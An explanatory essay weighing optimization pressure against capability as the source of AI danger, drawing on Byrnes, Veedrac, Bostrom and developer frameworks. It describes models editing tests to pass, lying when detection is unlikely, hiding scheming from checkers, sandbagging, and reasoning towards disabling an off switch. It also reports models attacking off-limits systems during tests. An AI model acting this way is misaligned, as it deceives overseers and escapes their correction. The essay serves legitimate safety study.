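# Is it optimization pressure or intelligence that makes AI systems dangerous?

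## What do "optimization pressure" and "intelligence" mean, and can one vary without the other?

AI safety researchers disagree about why AI systems could cause serious harm, including harm that nobody asked for. Some attribute this danger to intelligence, because a system that can do more can do more damage. Others attribute it to optimization, the search for whatever scores best on some objective, because the objectives that developers can write down rarely match what people want. Developers could make a system safer by training it differently, without making it less capable, if the danger comes from optimization but not if it comes from intelligence.

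Suppose a company makes two copies of a language model (a program that produces text). Engineers train one copy to imitate records of good programmers at work. They train the other by running the programs it writes against automatic tests and strengthening whatever led to a pass. Afterwards, each copy solves 70 out of 100 new programming problems. Are they equally dangerous?

One could say yes, because anything harmful one copy can write, the other can write too. One could also say no, because the copies got credit for different things. Good programmers rarely edit the tests to make a broken program pass, so the records contain few examples of that trick. But the automatic tests give an edited test file the same credit as a working program. If the second copy ever tried the trick, its training made the trick more likely.

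The example assumes that someone can hold ability equal while changing the training. Whether that assumption makes sense depends on what the words mean.

### Capability, proxy and pressure

Capability is what a system can do when someone directs it at a task. Competence and intelligence mean the same thing here, except where a writer defines intelligence more narrowly. The true objective is what people want from the system, and the proxy is the measurable objective that developers optimize instead. In the example, the true objective is working software and the proxy is the test result.

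A proxy can be a good guide to an objective until someone optimizes for it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) gives the example of an exam. Marks normally go together with understanding, but students with a strong enough incentive may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding. This weakening or reversal of the link between proxy and true objective is called the Goodhart effect, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

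Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects behaviour for its score on an objective. Karwowski and colleagues quantify it using small artificial worlds, such as grids of squares for a simulated agent to cross, each with a true reward and a proxy reward that differs from it. They computed how an agent would act if it pursued the proxy more or less strictly. A setting α controls how random the agent's choices are, and the pressure is λ = e^(−α). The agent acts almost at random when λ is near 0, and almost always takes the action with the highest proxy value when λ is near 1.

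In one of the two versions, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the total proxy reward available after that action. If cheating has a Q of 0.8 and studying has a Q of 0.6, the agent cheats 55% of the time at α = 1 and 98% of the time at α = 0.05. The Q values are exact in both cases, so the agent has the same information about its world, and only how strictly it acts on that information changes.

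That separates pressure from competence very cleanly, but the agent's proxy score rises with the pressure, so an observer who measured ability by that score would conclude that the agent had become more able. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, so pressure on a wrong measure does not always do harm, at least in small worlds with randomly drawn rewards.

### Three things called optimization

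Much confusion in this debate comes from using one word for processes that happen in different places.

Training is one of them. A neural network has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training searches for parameters that do well on an objective. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes this with its behavioral selection model, in which a pattern inside the network gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The result also depends on what the network tends to learn regardless of the objective.

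Developers can also select among outputs after training. In a method called best-of-n, they draw several answers from a model, score them and keep the best one. The model doesn't change, but the answers that reach the user have been selected for their high scores. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski treats this kind of filter as the most basic form of selection, and a weak one, because it runs only once. Natural selection is much stronger because it repeats the process many times.

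Finally, the model itself may optimize when it plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but its designer did the searching, so by this definition the cap is optimized without being an optimizer. The same is true of most image classifiers.

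A network that plans has its own objective, and training does not guarantee that this objective matches the one the developers used. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, where every door in training is red. The agent might learn to head for doors or for red things. Either would earn full reward in training, but an agent that heads for red things would fail if the doors were blue.

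Not everyone accepts internal search as the dividing line. Demski points to heat-seeking missiles, thermostats and plants, which steer towards a result by reacting to feedback and may never compare alternatives. He calls this control, as opposed to selection among alternatives, and argues that a system could use it to push powerfully in a bad direction without any explicit plan. A chess program does both, since it searches through many moves to steer one real game. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) similarly distinguishes running an optimization algorithm from pushing one's surroundings in a certain direction. Skalse saw no good argument that a powerful solver of the first kind would unexpectedly become a system of the second kind. A reply to the post suggested that this could happen through continued training, which can change the solver even if it doesn't change itself.

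Direct optimization, like planning, searches for an answer afresh, while amortised optimization, like habit, relies on a response stored during earlier training. A summary of Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" describes these as two ends of a spectrum, with a middle ground between them.

The only certain difference between the two copies in the example is their training. Either might plan. Programmers plan, so a good enough imitation of one may have to plan too. Experiments are needed to find out whether score-based training produces more planning, or planning towards worse ends.

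### How developers train a language model

The usual sequence has four stages, and the objective changes along the way.

Developers first train the network to predict text. They show it an enormous amount and adjust its parameters so that it gives higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, because many documents do neither.

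Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same method on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, typically questions paired with the kind of answer the developers want. This is imitation learning, since the model learns to produce what a demonstrator would have.

In the third stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model starts to learn from its own attempts. It produces an answer, the answer receives a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. In RL from human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The language model then trains against those predictions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, describes the target as a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself. Citing a survey by Casper and colleagues, it says this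 target is narrow because feedback is sparse, raters are inconsistent and often not experts, and the reward model learns from a small range of behaviour. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the language model moves too far from its earlier behaviour.

The last stage is RL on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. No rater has to read the attempts, so a model can make a great many. The score-trained copy in the example went through this kind of training.

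Training a model to predict text already involves a vast amount of optimization, in the sense of a search through parameters. RL differs in its objective. During prediction and fine-tuning, the model gets credit for matching a text that already exists, and gets none for a clever trick that no author used. In RL, it gets credit for any answer that scores well, including answers that nobody thought of. Researchers who blame optimization pressure generally mean this second kind, pressure towards a result by any route.

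### Two definitions that tie intelligence to goals

Some of the dispute is already present in how people define intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, measures how well a process steers the world. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the process. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved, and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target it hit:

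power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Yudkowsky, an influential early writer on AI risk, then defines intelligence as efficient optimization, meaning optimization power divided by the resources used. He calls natural selection stupid by human standards because it used so much time and material to produce butterflies, even though no engineer can build one. Six weeks later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he added the requirement that intelligence optimize efficiently across many domains.

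On this account, a highly intelligent system that optimizes very little is close to a contradiction. Yudkowsky also holds that the concept of a "powerful optimization process" is enough to discuss AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, and that a system that steers only weakly can do little harm or good on that scale. He is hard to place on either side of the question because he thinks optimization and intelligence are nearly the same thing.

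The bits measure the result, which gives another reason to distinguish optimization pressure from intelligence. A reader who returned to *Measuring Optimization Power* years later admitted to having confused power, which an observer can see from the effects, with effort or pressure, which depends on the search that produced them. If the imitating copy writes a program as good as the score-trained copy's, it scores as many bits, even if it did no searching when it wrote the program. Yudkowsky's definition makes intelligence nearly identical to optimization *power*, but not to optimization *pressure*. Natural selection, for example, exerts strong pressure with no intelligence behind it.

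Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reached a related definition by collecting psychologists' definitions and looking for what they had in common. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals across many different environments. This definition requires the agent to have a goal. They allow that an agent without one might be intelligent, but its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. To supply a goal, they use the framework of reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a reward signal and aims to collect as much reward as possible.

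This definition ties intelligence to goals more loosely than it may seem. The ability has to work for many goals, and the environment supplies each goal through the reward. A system could therefore score highly and still have no particular aim once the rewards stop. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether a system trained with rewards is likely to turn out this way.

Researchers usually have only a score on a capability test, such as the 70 out of 100 in the example, not a measure of either quantity. Legg and Hutter distinguish static tests, which check knowledge and the ability to solve one-off problems, from dynamic tests, which check how well someone learns from feedback over a series of problems. A fixed set of programming questions is static. It does not show how the copies would adapt to an unfamiliar setting, which Legg and Hutter's definition requires, or what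 resources they used, which Yudkowsky's requires. Legg and Hutter also warn, in discussing animals, that when a test relies on rewards, the result reflects both the ability to solve the task and the ability to find out what the task is. Similarly, a model with long practice at passing automatic tests may do better partly because it has learned what such tests accept. Experimenters who report that two copies have "the same capability" can therefore rarely claim much more than equal scores on that test.

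### Three hypotheses

Danger here means both how likely a system is to do serious harm and how bad that harm would be. On the pressure hypothesis, danger increases with optimization pressure towards a flawed proxy. On the capability hypothesis, it increases with capability, however the system was trained. On the joint hypothesis, danger requires both, because a badly aimed system with little ability achieves little, and a capable system may do no harm if nothing has pushed it towards a bad result.

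| Hypothesis | Same capability, more pressure | Same pressure, more capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Danger rises | Danger stays about the same |
| Capability | Danger stays about the same | Danger rises, even in systems that only imitate |
| Joint | Danger rises, and rises more in abler systems | Danger rises under strong pressure and stays low under weak pressure |

If the score-trained copy behaved much worse than the other, that result could count against the capability hypothesis. It could not distinguish the pressure hypothesis from the joint one, because both predict it. Distinguishing those two would take at least four systems: a weak pair and a capable pair, each with one imitator and one score-trained model.

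Real experiments seldom vary pressure or ability alone. Training on a score often raises both, so a model that behaves worse afterwards is consistent with all three hypotheses until someone compares it with an equally able model that was trained differently. Comparing large and small models to test the effect of ability has a similar problem, because developers may also have given the larger model more RL, and so more pressure.

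Most experiments also count how often a model misbehaves, but danger also depends on how much harm each failure does. A very capable model that cheats once in a thousand attempts could do far more damage than a weak model that cheats on every test. If more capable models turned out to cheat less often, that would be evidence against a simple version of the capability hypothesis, but its defenders could still reply that the rare failures had become more harmful.

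## Why do some researchers locate the danger in optimization?

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that an AI system with no goals of its own, and so no reason to harm anyone, could still cause a catastrophe if it were good enough at finding what works. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that the way a system finds what works determines whether it is ruthless. Both blame optimization but mean different things by it, and only Byrnes's version gives developers much reason to think that a different training method would be safer.

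### A text predictor with no goals

Veedrac tells a story about a language model whose builder has read the arguments about AI risk and tried to leave out everything dangerous. The model predicts text and, with a little fine-tuning, answers questions. It has better intuition than any human, but it has no desires. It keeps no memory between uses and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. It has no knowledge of the computer it runs on and no preference for acting on the real world over a fictional one.

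The builder asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the builder asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all of the code.

The prompt describes a smart and helpful language model, so the model predicts what such an assistant would say, and trying many ideas at once is a good way to get paperclips. This explains the answer without a hidden motive. The model makes up the name of the command that calls it because it can't know the real one.

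The builder in the story doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if the builder had. The program might crash or place some unwanted orders. Or one of the copies of the model it calls might notice that the copies are coordinating badly and suggest telling later copies how much time remains. To do that, a copy has to rewrite the program that called it, and the rewritten program can then make further improvements to itself. The programs spread across the builder's computers. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, becomes better organized than the others and shuts them down. The system as a whole now pursues paperclips ruthlessly, although the model inside it is no smarter than before and still wants nothing.

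Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean how close something comes to the best possible answer. A good enough answer will often involve making an agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, because agents are effective tools for getting things done. Forbidding the model to call itself achieves little, because it can recommend calling another model. Even if people ask it only for advice about running a paperclip factory, it may help them invent self-replicating machines, which could kill everyone if somebody sent them the wrong instructions. Veedrac compares this to human history, in which research on DNA has put engineered viruses within reach even though nobody pursued it as part of a long plan to end the human race.

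The first half of the story is more convincing than the second. A text predictor could plausibly suggest a program like this one, but the program could grow into a coordinated system only if a lot of fragile code happened to work. One commenter also doubted that the model plans as little as the story suggests. Predicting what people write includes predicting their plans, and a model can pass notes to its later self by writing them into its own prompt. Veedrac replied that training would discourage such note-keeping, but agreed that it might not always do so.

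### Agency and optimization power are not independent

One reader took *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* to mean that agency is "orthogonal" to optimization power, so that a system could have any amount of one with any amount of the other. Veedrac called this a reasonable takeaway. Another commenter called it clearly false for any reasonable definition of the two terms.

Veedrac defended it by saying that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying them out, or from wanting someone to. The critic answered that an agent also has to think while it carries out a plan. Veedrac agreed that actions come one at a time, as they do in the story, but held that thinking of a good next action is still different from taking it.

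The critic is right that agency and optimization power are not independent. *Agents are dangerous*, a page from a wiki on the theory of agents, points out that agents can give themselves more optimization power. This happens in Veedrac's story, where the model stays the same but the programs around it make the whole system far more powerful. But the argument depends only on the claim that a system can supply a dangerous plan without having any goals, which the objection doesn't refute. Veedrac points out that a nuclear weapon is highly optimized without being an agent, while a dog is an agent but isn't very dangerous.

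Another objection was that most highly optimized results are harmless. Measuring a piece of wood to the nearest atom, for example, produces only a number on paper, even if the equipment is dangerous. Veedrac replied that a measurement is harmless because the request leaves so little room for unusual answers. A request for the fastest possible baseball leaves much more room, and Veedrac thinks a sufficiently optimized baseball would end the world. A commenter suggested that this is because people can live only while many conditions, such as the amount of oxygen in the air, stay within narrow limits, and pushing anything to an extreme is likely to break some of those limits.

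The surviving part of the argument does not clearly support the pressure hypothesis. Veedrac writes that the danger comes from "being really, really good at general tasks", which is a description of capability. If the imitating copy and the score-trained copy in the programming example can both write the paperclip program, Veedrac's argument applies equally to both. Veedrac reads Yudkowsky as putting the search for good outcomes at the core of the risk, but in Veedrac's story, searches happen only during training, where they hurt nobody, and in the programs the model writes. A developer who accepted the argument would worry about what people ask the model for and which of its answers they act on, and would gain little by switching to imitation.

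### Two explanations for impressive feats

Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn in roughly the way the brain does, attributes the danger to how a system chooses its actions. He expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, to be willing to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies. He expects this "by default", meaning unless someone invents techniques that don't exist yet.

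An AI that chose its actions at random would never run an innovative company for years or invent a new science. If an AI does such things, something must explain how it finds the right actions, and Byrnes knows of only two explanations that work. One is outcome-directed search, which he calls consequentialism, where the system searches for actions that will bring about a particular future, as RL and planning algorithms do. The other is imitation of skilled people.

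Byrnes thinks outcome-directed search is ruthless by default because its purpose is to find whatever maximizes an objective, whereas a system that imitates people isn't, because people aren't. Researchers who worked with such search algorithms in the 2010s often saw this ruthlessness. In one case Byrnes cites, a student used a process modelled on evolution to create a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. The program made moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by forfeit.

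That did no harm, because the player could do nothing outside the game and the student could fix the flaw. Developers have generally made these algorithms useful by patching one exploit after another. Byrnes argues that patching stops working once a system can foresee the patch, because the system then has a reason to hide what it is doing. He thinks search makes a system ruthless and capability makes that hard to correct, which puts him closest to the joint hypothesis.

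He calls these algorithms "ruthless-ifiers" because they turn mild objectives into extreme ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an effort to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them, and "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

The second change happens because a trainer can punish only the lies that someone detects. Suppose a system gains 1 extra point for a lie but loses 10 points if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is p, the average gain from lying is 1 − 10p, which is positive whenever p is below 10%. A system that lies only when p is 2% gains an average of 0.8 points per lie, so it outscores a system that never lies, and training on the score favours it. Lying selectively in this way requires good estimates of p, so a more capable system can gain more from it. A system trained to imitate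 people gets no credit for estimating p unless those people also lied selectively.

Byrnes thinks that rewarding a system for being nice is unlikely to make it value niceness itself, at least with any obvious kind of reward. If the reward comes whenever a supervisor smiles, the system could learn to want to be nice or to want the supervisor to smile. Wanting smiles matches the reward more closely, and a smile is an easier concept to learn. Byrnes also denies that his argument depends on perfect optimization. He calls a system ruthless if it has no concern for people, and such a system can still make mistakes or want a mixture of many things.

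### Byrnes's either/or

In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes argues that the language models of early 2026 owe their abilities mainly to imitation, so he does not expect them to be ruthless by default. But he doesn't think developers can reach superintelligence safely by sticking with imitation. If language models go on relying on it, he thinks they will never get far beyond what people already know, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. Otherwise, someone will get language models to superintelligence by making them rely on outcome-directed search. Byrnes expects the first, but says it hardly matters because the resulting superintelligence would be ruthless by default in both cases.

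If he is right, optimization pressure and capability can vary separately only up to a point. A developer today can build quite an able system that mostly imitates, but ASI would require outcome-directed search. At that level, nobody could compare an imitator with an equally able system that had learned from rewards. A developer who chose imitation for safety would also limit what the system could do, and competitors would have a strong reason to exceed that limit. Byrnes speaks of a quadrillion-dollar market for AI that can invent things as humanity has.

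All of this depends on there being a limit to what imitation can achieve. Byrnes argues for such a limit by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they could make as much progress as people have made since 30,000 BC, also without outside training data.

The models could store their discoveries as text to read, but Byrnes thinks they would cope badly with whole fields of interlocking ideas that their training never touched. They could instead update their own parameters, but something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right, and if they instead kept whatever worked, they would be selecting by outcomes, which over the centuries would outweigh what they had learned from people. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* adds that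 if someone built a loop that gathered new data and retrained the model on it, the learning would come from the loop and not from imitation.

Victor Levoso replied that this describes a failure to imitate people well, not a limit on imitation. People invented writing, so a perfect imitator would invent it too. Byrnes agrees about an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, but not about real ones. He thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a field that nobody has invented.

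Levoso also asked whether competent adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking very good notes. Byrnes thought not, because if they tried to invent linear algebra, each would need more than an hour just to absorb the concepts in the notes, and nobody would ever add new ones.

The ceiling is a prediction about what current methods can do, and experience could prove it wrong. One of Byrnes's critics leans slightly toward betting that small changes will be enough, such as occasionally fine-tuning a model on its own reasoning. Not everyone who studies AI risk assumes that very capable systems must pursue goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* analyzes possible futures, including some in which advanced AI systems are more like tools.

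### Whether there are only two explanations

Several commenters asked how Byrnes knew there were only two. He answered that programmers can also achieve impressive things by writing the rules themselves, but he doesn't think this leads to ASI. He added that if there were another plausible approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. This is a good reason to think nobody has found a third explanation yet, but it only weakly supports the claim that none exists.

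One commenter proposed letting a very smart model think for a long time, then fine-tuning it on the best of its work. Byrnes expects the model's mistakes to get into its training data and make it worse with each round. He says that if the method did reach superintelligence, that might be good news compared with what he expects. Another commenter pointed out that people also learn from observations that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor a risky kind of search.

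Both explanations can also apply to a single system. A model that imitates people may learn their scruples along with their planning. Byrnes's argument is about where a system's abilities come from, and it gives no clear prediction for a system that got half of them from each source.

According to a further comment, a planning system has no direct access to the world, so it maximizes its own estimate of how good an outcome would be. In principle, that estimate could depend on whether the system keeps its promises. A long enough search might then find plans that the system wrongly judges to keep its promises. But such errors would also spoil its other plans, so developers may have to fix them to build a capable planner. If so, progress on capability might also make it easier to give a system decent goals.

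### Are people a counterexample?

According to Byrnes, people learn by RL and planning rather than by the kind of imitation that trains language models. For example, a mathematician whose proof strategy fails becomes less likely to try it on a similar problem. Yet most people care about others, so outcome-directed search does not always produce a sociopath.

Byrnes replies that evolution gave people an unusual set of rewards, which leads them to care about their friends and want to fit in. Nobody knows how to write a reward like that for a machine. Evolution found it by trying out a vast number of slightly different brains, and doing the same with AI would take more computation than developers have. Byrnes cites an estimate by Ajeya Cotra that he takes to mean evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times. He concludes that a solution probably exists, though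 he says kindness may depend on growing up in a human body and a human community.

This is a reasonable reply, but it narrows his claim. If people can search for good outcomes without being ruthless, then search is dangerous only when it serves the wrong objective. Two systems might search equally hard, and one might be much safer because its rewards led it to care about people. The pressure hypothesis allows for this, since it concerns pressure towards a flawed proxy. But it means that developers can make a system safer either by weakening the search or by improving the objective, and Byrnes works on the second.

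One commenter doubted that developers would need to copy any special human instinct. People who seemed like good allies did better in evolution, and the commenter argued that actually being a good ally was the best way to seem like one, because pretending takes effort and others see through it. The commenter said developers could apply similar pressure by having other AI systems check for deception. Byrnes answered that lying is tiring mainly because most people dislike it, and that a clever and ruthless system could copy anything that made a kind one successful.

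His answer assumes that the checkers can't see what the system is thinking. He says that if they could, they would find it scheming, but training it on what they found would teach it to hide its thoughts. The commenter expected the checks to improve as the systems did, and neither he nor the commenter could show which would improve faster.

Other commenters argued that human behavior offers little reassurance, citing wars and factory farming. Byrnes agrees that an ASI could be callous towards humans without being a sociopath, as people often are towards their enemies, but he claims that it would care about nobody at all.

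### Could human-like goals survive?

Language models start out as imitations of people. Levoso described the optimists' case that RL might therefore turn them into systems that pursue outcomes but keep human-like goals. Levoso, however, thinks developers would probably make such systems ruthless by accident unless they really knew what they were doing or got extremely lucky. Another commenter thought it more than 50% likely that the result would be "nice AIs". This commenter relied on character training, which teaches a model to behave like a particular decent character, and proposed continuing it for as long as the model kept learning.

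Byrnes objected that later learning dilutes the original training. If a model learns from P units of human text and then from N units of its own experience, the human share is P ÷ (P + N), which approaches zero as N grows. The commenter replied that developers can keep adding character training. If it made up a tenth of all the new material, its share of the total would approach a tenth as the model kept learning.

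That answers the point about dilution, but a tenth of the training material may not have a tenth of the influence on behaviour. If developers train character by scoring the model's behaviour, a model that is good at search may learn to satisfy the scorer, just as it may learn to tell only the lies that nobody catches. Imitation makes this problem smaller because it doesn't reward loopholes.

A commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent even when RL dominated their training. Byrnes replied with three outcomes that might confuse him, though he said that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. He would "definitely" be confused if a company skipped text prediction, trained a system only by RL from a random start, and got one that wasn't a sociopath. He would "probably" be confused if this happened after so much RL that the model's written reasoning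 no longer resembled any language, and "maybe" if it happened in models whose results had almost no chance of coming from the base model, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰.

In each of these cases, RL has overwhelmed imitation, which takes more than spending most of the computing power on RL. The good behaviour of an ordinary language model is therefore weak evidence against Byrnes's view. But he also has the impression that RL has already made such models somewhat more ruthless. Experimenters can test that by giving copies of the same model different training.

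## Why do others hold that competence itself is the hazard?

The simplest reason to worry about competence is that a more capable system can do more harm. The tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponent harmed nobody, because it could act only within the game. A system that searched just as hard for ways to win but could also break into computers could harm people outside the game.

This argument shows that capability is necessary for danger, but not that a capable enough system would be dangerous whatever its goals and training. Capability is also necessary under the joint hypothesis, so Byrnes could accept the whole argument. It counts only against the simple pressure hypothesis, which predicts that more pressure brings more danger even in a system that can't do anything harmful.

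The danger also depends on the kind of ability. Being able to beat every human at chess doesn't enable a program to hurt anyone, but a model that plays chess badly may still be very good at finding security flaws. Developers therefore test for particular abilities. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked ability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

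Such tests are useful even to someone who blames optimization. If a model really can't write a working attack, no flaw in its training rewards will make it carry one out. But testers see only what the model does on the test, and a model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it among the risks it is still learning to measure.

### Misuse needs no search inside the model

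Suppose an attacker asks both copies of the programming model for a program that breaks into a hospital's computers. If both can write it and neither refuses, the attacker gets the same help from each. How they were trained doesn't matter here, because the attacker supplies the goal and the model only has to answer well.

This case is a bigger problem for the pressure hypothesis than the tic-tac-toe program is. The system only imitates, yet it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, as the capability hypothesis predicts. The attacker, rather than the system, does the outcome-directed search.

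Capability is still not quite enough. Someone has to want to do harm, get the model to cooperate, and otherwise lack the kind of help it provides. A model with millions of users will almost certainly have a few who want to do harm, and developers try to stop them with refusals and filters. Experimenters can test whether the model's help would make the difference.

### A laboratory trial with novices

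In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading language models of mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one commonly used in gene therapy, and the models ran without the separate safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

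The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The group with access to language models did, however, do numerically better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. The group with access had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with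 a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence about small or moderate effects. One more success among the people with language models would have made the two rates almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Still, the combined estimate makes it unlikely that these models tripled a typical novice's chance of success.

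The participants' records suggest why models that do well on biology tests helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices couldn't recognize bad answers. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

The gap was much larger when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% when they had language models. That is a little more than a threefold increase, and the paper's description of them as 4.16 times more accurate is based on a ratio of odds. The two experiments suggest that language models supplied knowledge more readily than skill at the bench.

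The misuse argument is therefore stronger for some attackers than for others. Someone who already has laboratory skills might gain more than these novices did, and someone attacking computers needs no laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models and people's skill at using them keep improving. But they also gave the novices a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

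### Why almost any goal could lead to the same behaviour

When people misuse AI, they supply the goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers what would happen if a very capable system had a goal of its own. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligent system might want only to calculate the digits of pi. People therefore can't assume that a system will become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

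Calculating pi sounds harmless, so this thesis alone doesn't establish any danger. Bostrom adds the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims because those aims help with so many final goals. These aims include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek unlimited resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the count forever, because each check makes success slightly more certain.

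The same reasoning applies to staying in operation. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running and a 10% chance if someone switches it off, and there is a 5% chance that someone will. Its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 10% = 86%. Disabling the switch would raise the chance to 90%, whether the goal is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand.

Capability matters because an attempt to disable the off switch can fail. Suppose attempts fail with probability f, and a failed attempt always gets the agent switched off. Trying then gives the agent a 90% − (80% × f) chance of reaching its goal. Its chance is 86% if it leaves the switch alone, so trying is better only if f is below 5%. Making an agent more capable can therefore give it a reason to disable the switch, even if its goal stays exactly the same.

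Bostrom limits his claims in several ways. His orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals developers are likely to produce. An agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily or faces equally powerful rivals. Bostrom also allows that an artificial mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives.

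The argument's biggest limit is that it applies only to an agent that has a final goal and does whatever serves it. A system that plans well but has no final goal, like the model in Veedrac's story, would have no reason to interfere with the switch. Bostrom's two theses therefore imply that capability is nearly sufficient for danger in agents that pursue outcomes, unless their goals happen to include human welfare. They don't imply this for capable systems in general, which fits the joint hypothesis best. The distinction between such agents and other capable systems would matter less if Byrnes is right that superintelligence requires outcome-directed search.

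Bostrom also argues against relying on good behaviour, because an agent may cooperate while cooperation serves its goal, then turn on people when its situation changes. If so, developers could watch a model behave well for months and still not know what it would do with more power.

### How developers act on this view

Developers can measure a model's capabilities even when they can't be sure of its goals. OpenAI and Anthropic use such measurements to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

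OpenAI classes a model as High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and as Critical if it could open up new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the High level by producing working attacks on well-defended systems through zero-days (flaws nobody knew about). It reaches the Critical level if it can do this across many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad aim.

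OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. By September 1 it had decided that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer.

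OpenAI separates the danger of malicious users from the danger that Astra might take unauthorized actions itself. A capable model and a malicious person are enough for the first. For the second, according to OpenAI, the model must also be misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its developers intend. A more capable model can be less misaligned. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while the more capable Astra never tried.

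*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links capability to the risks of developing and testing models inside OpenAI. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and it held back some larger RL runs for longer. These delays don't show whether OpenAI was responding to capability or to optimization pressure, since RL can raise both.

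Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers help with new ones. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

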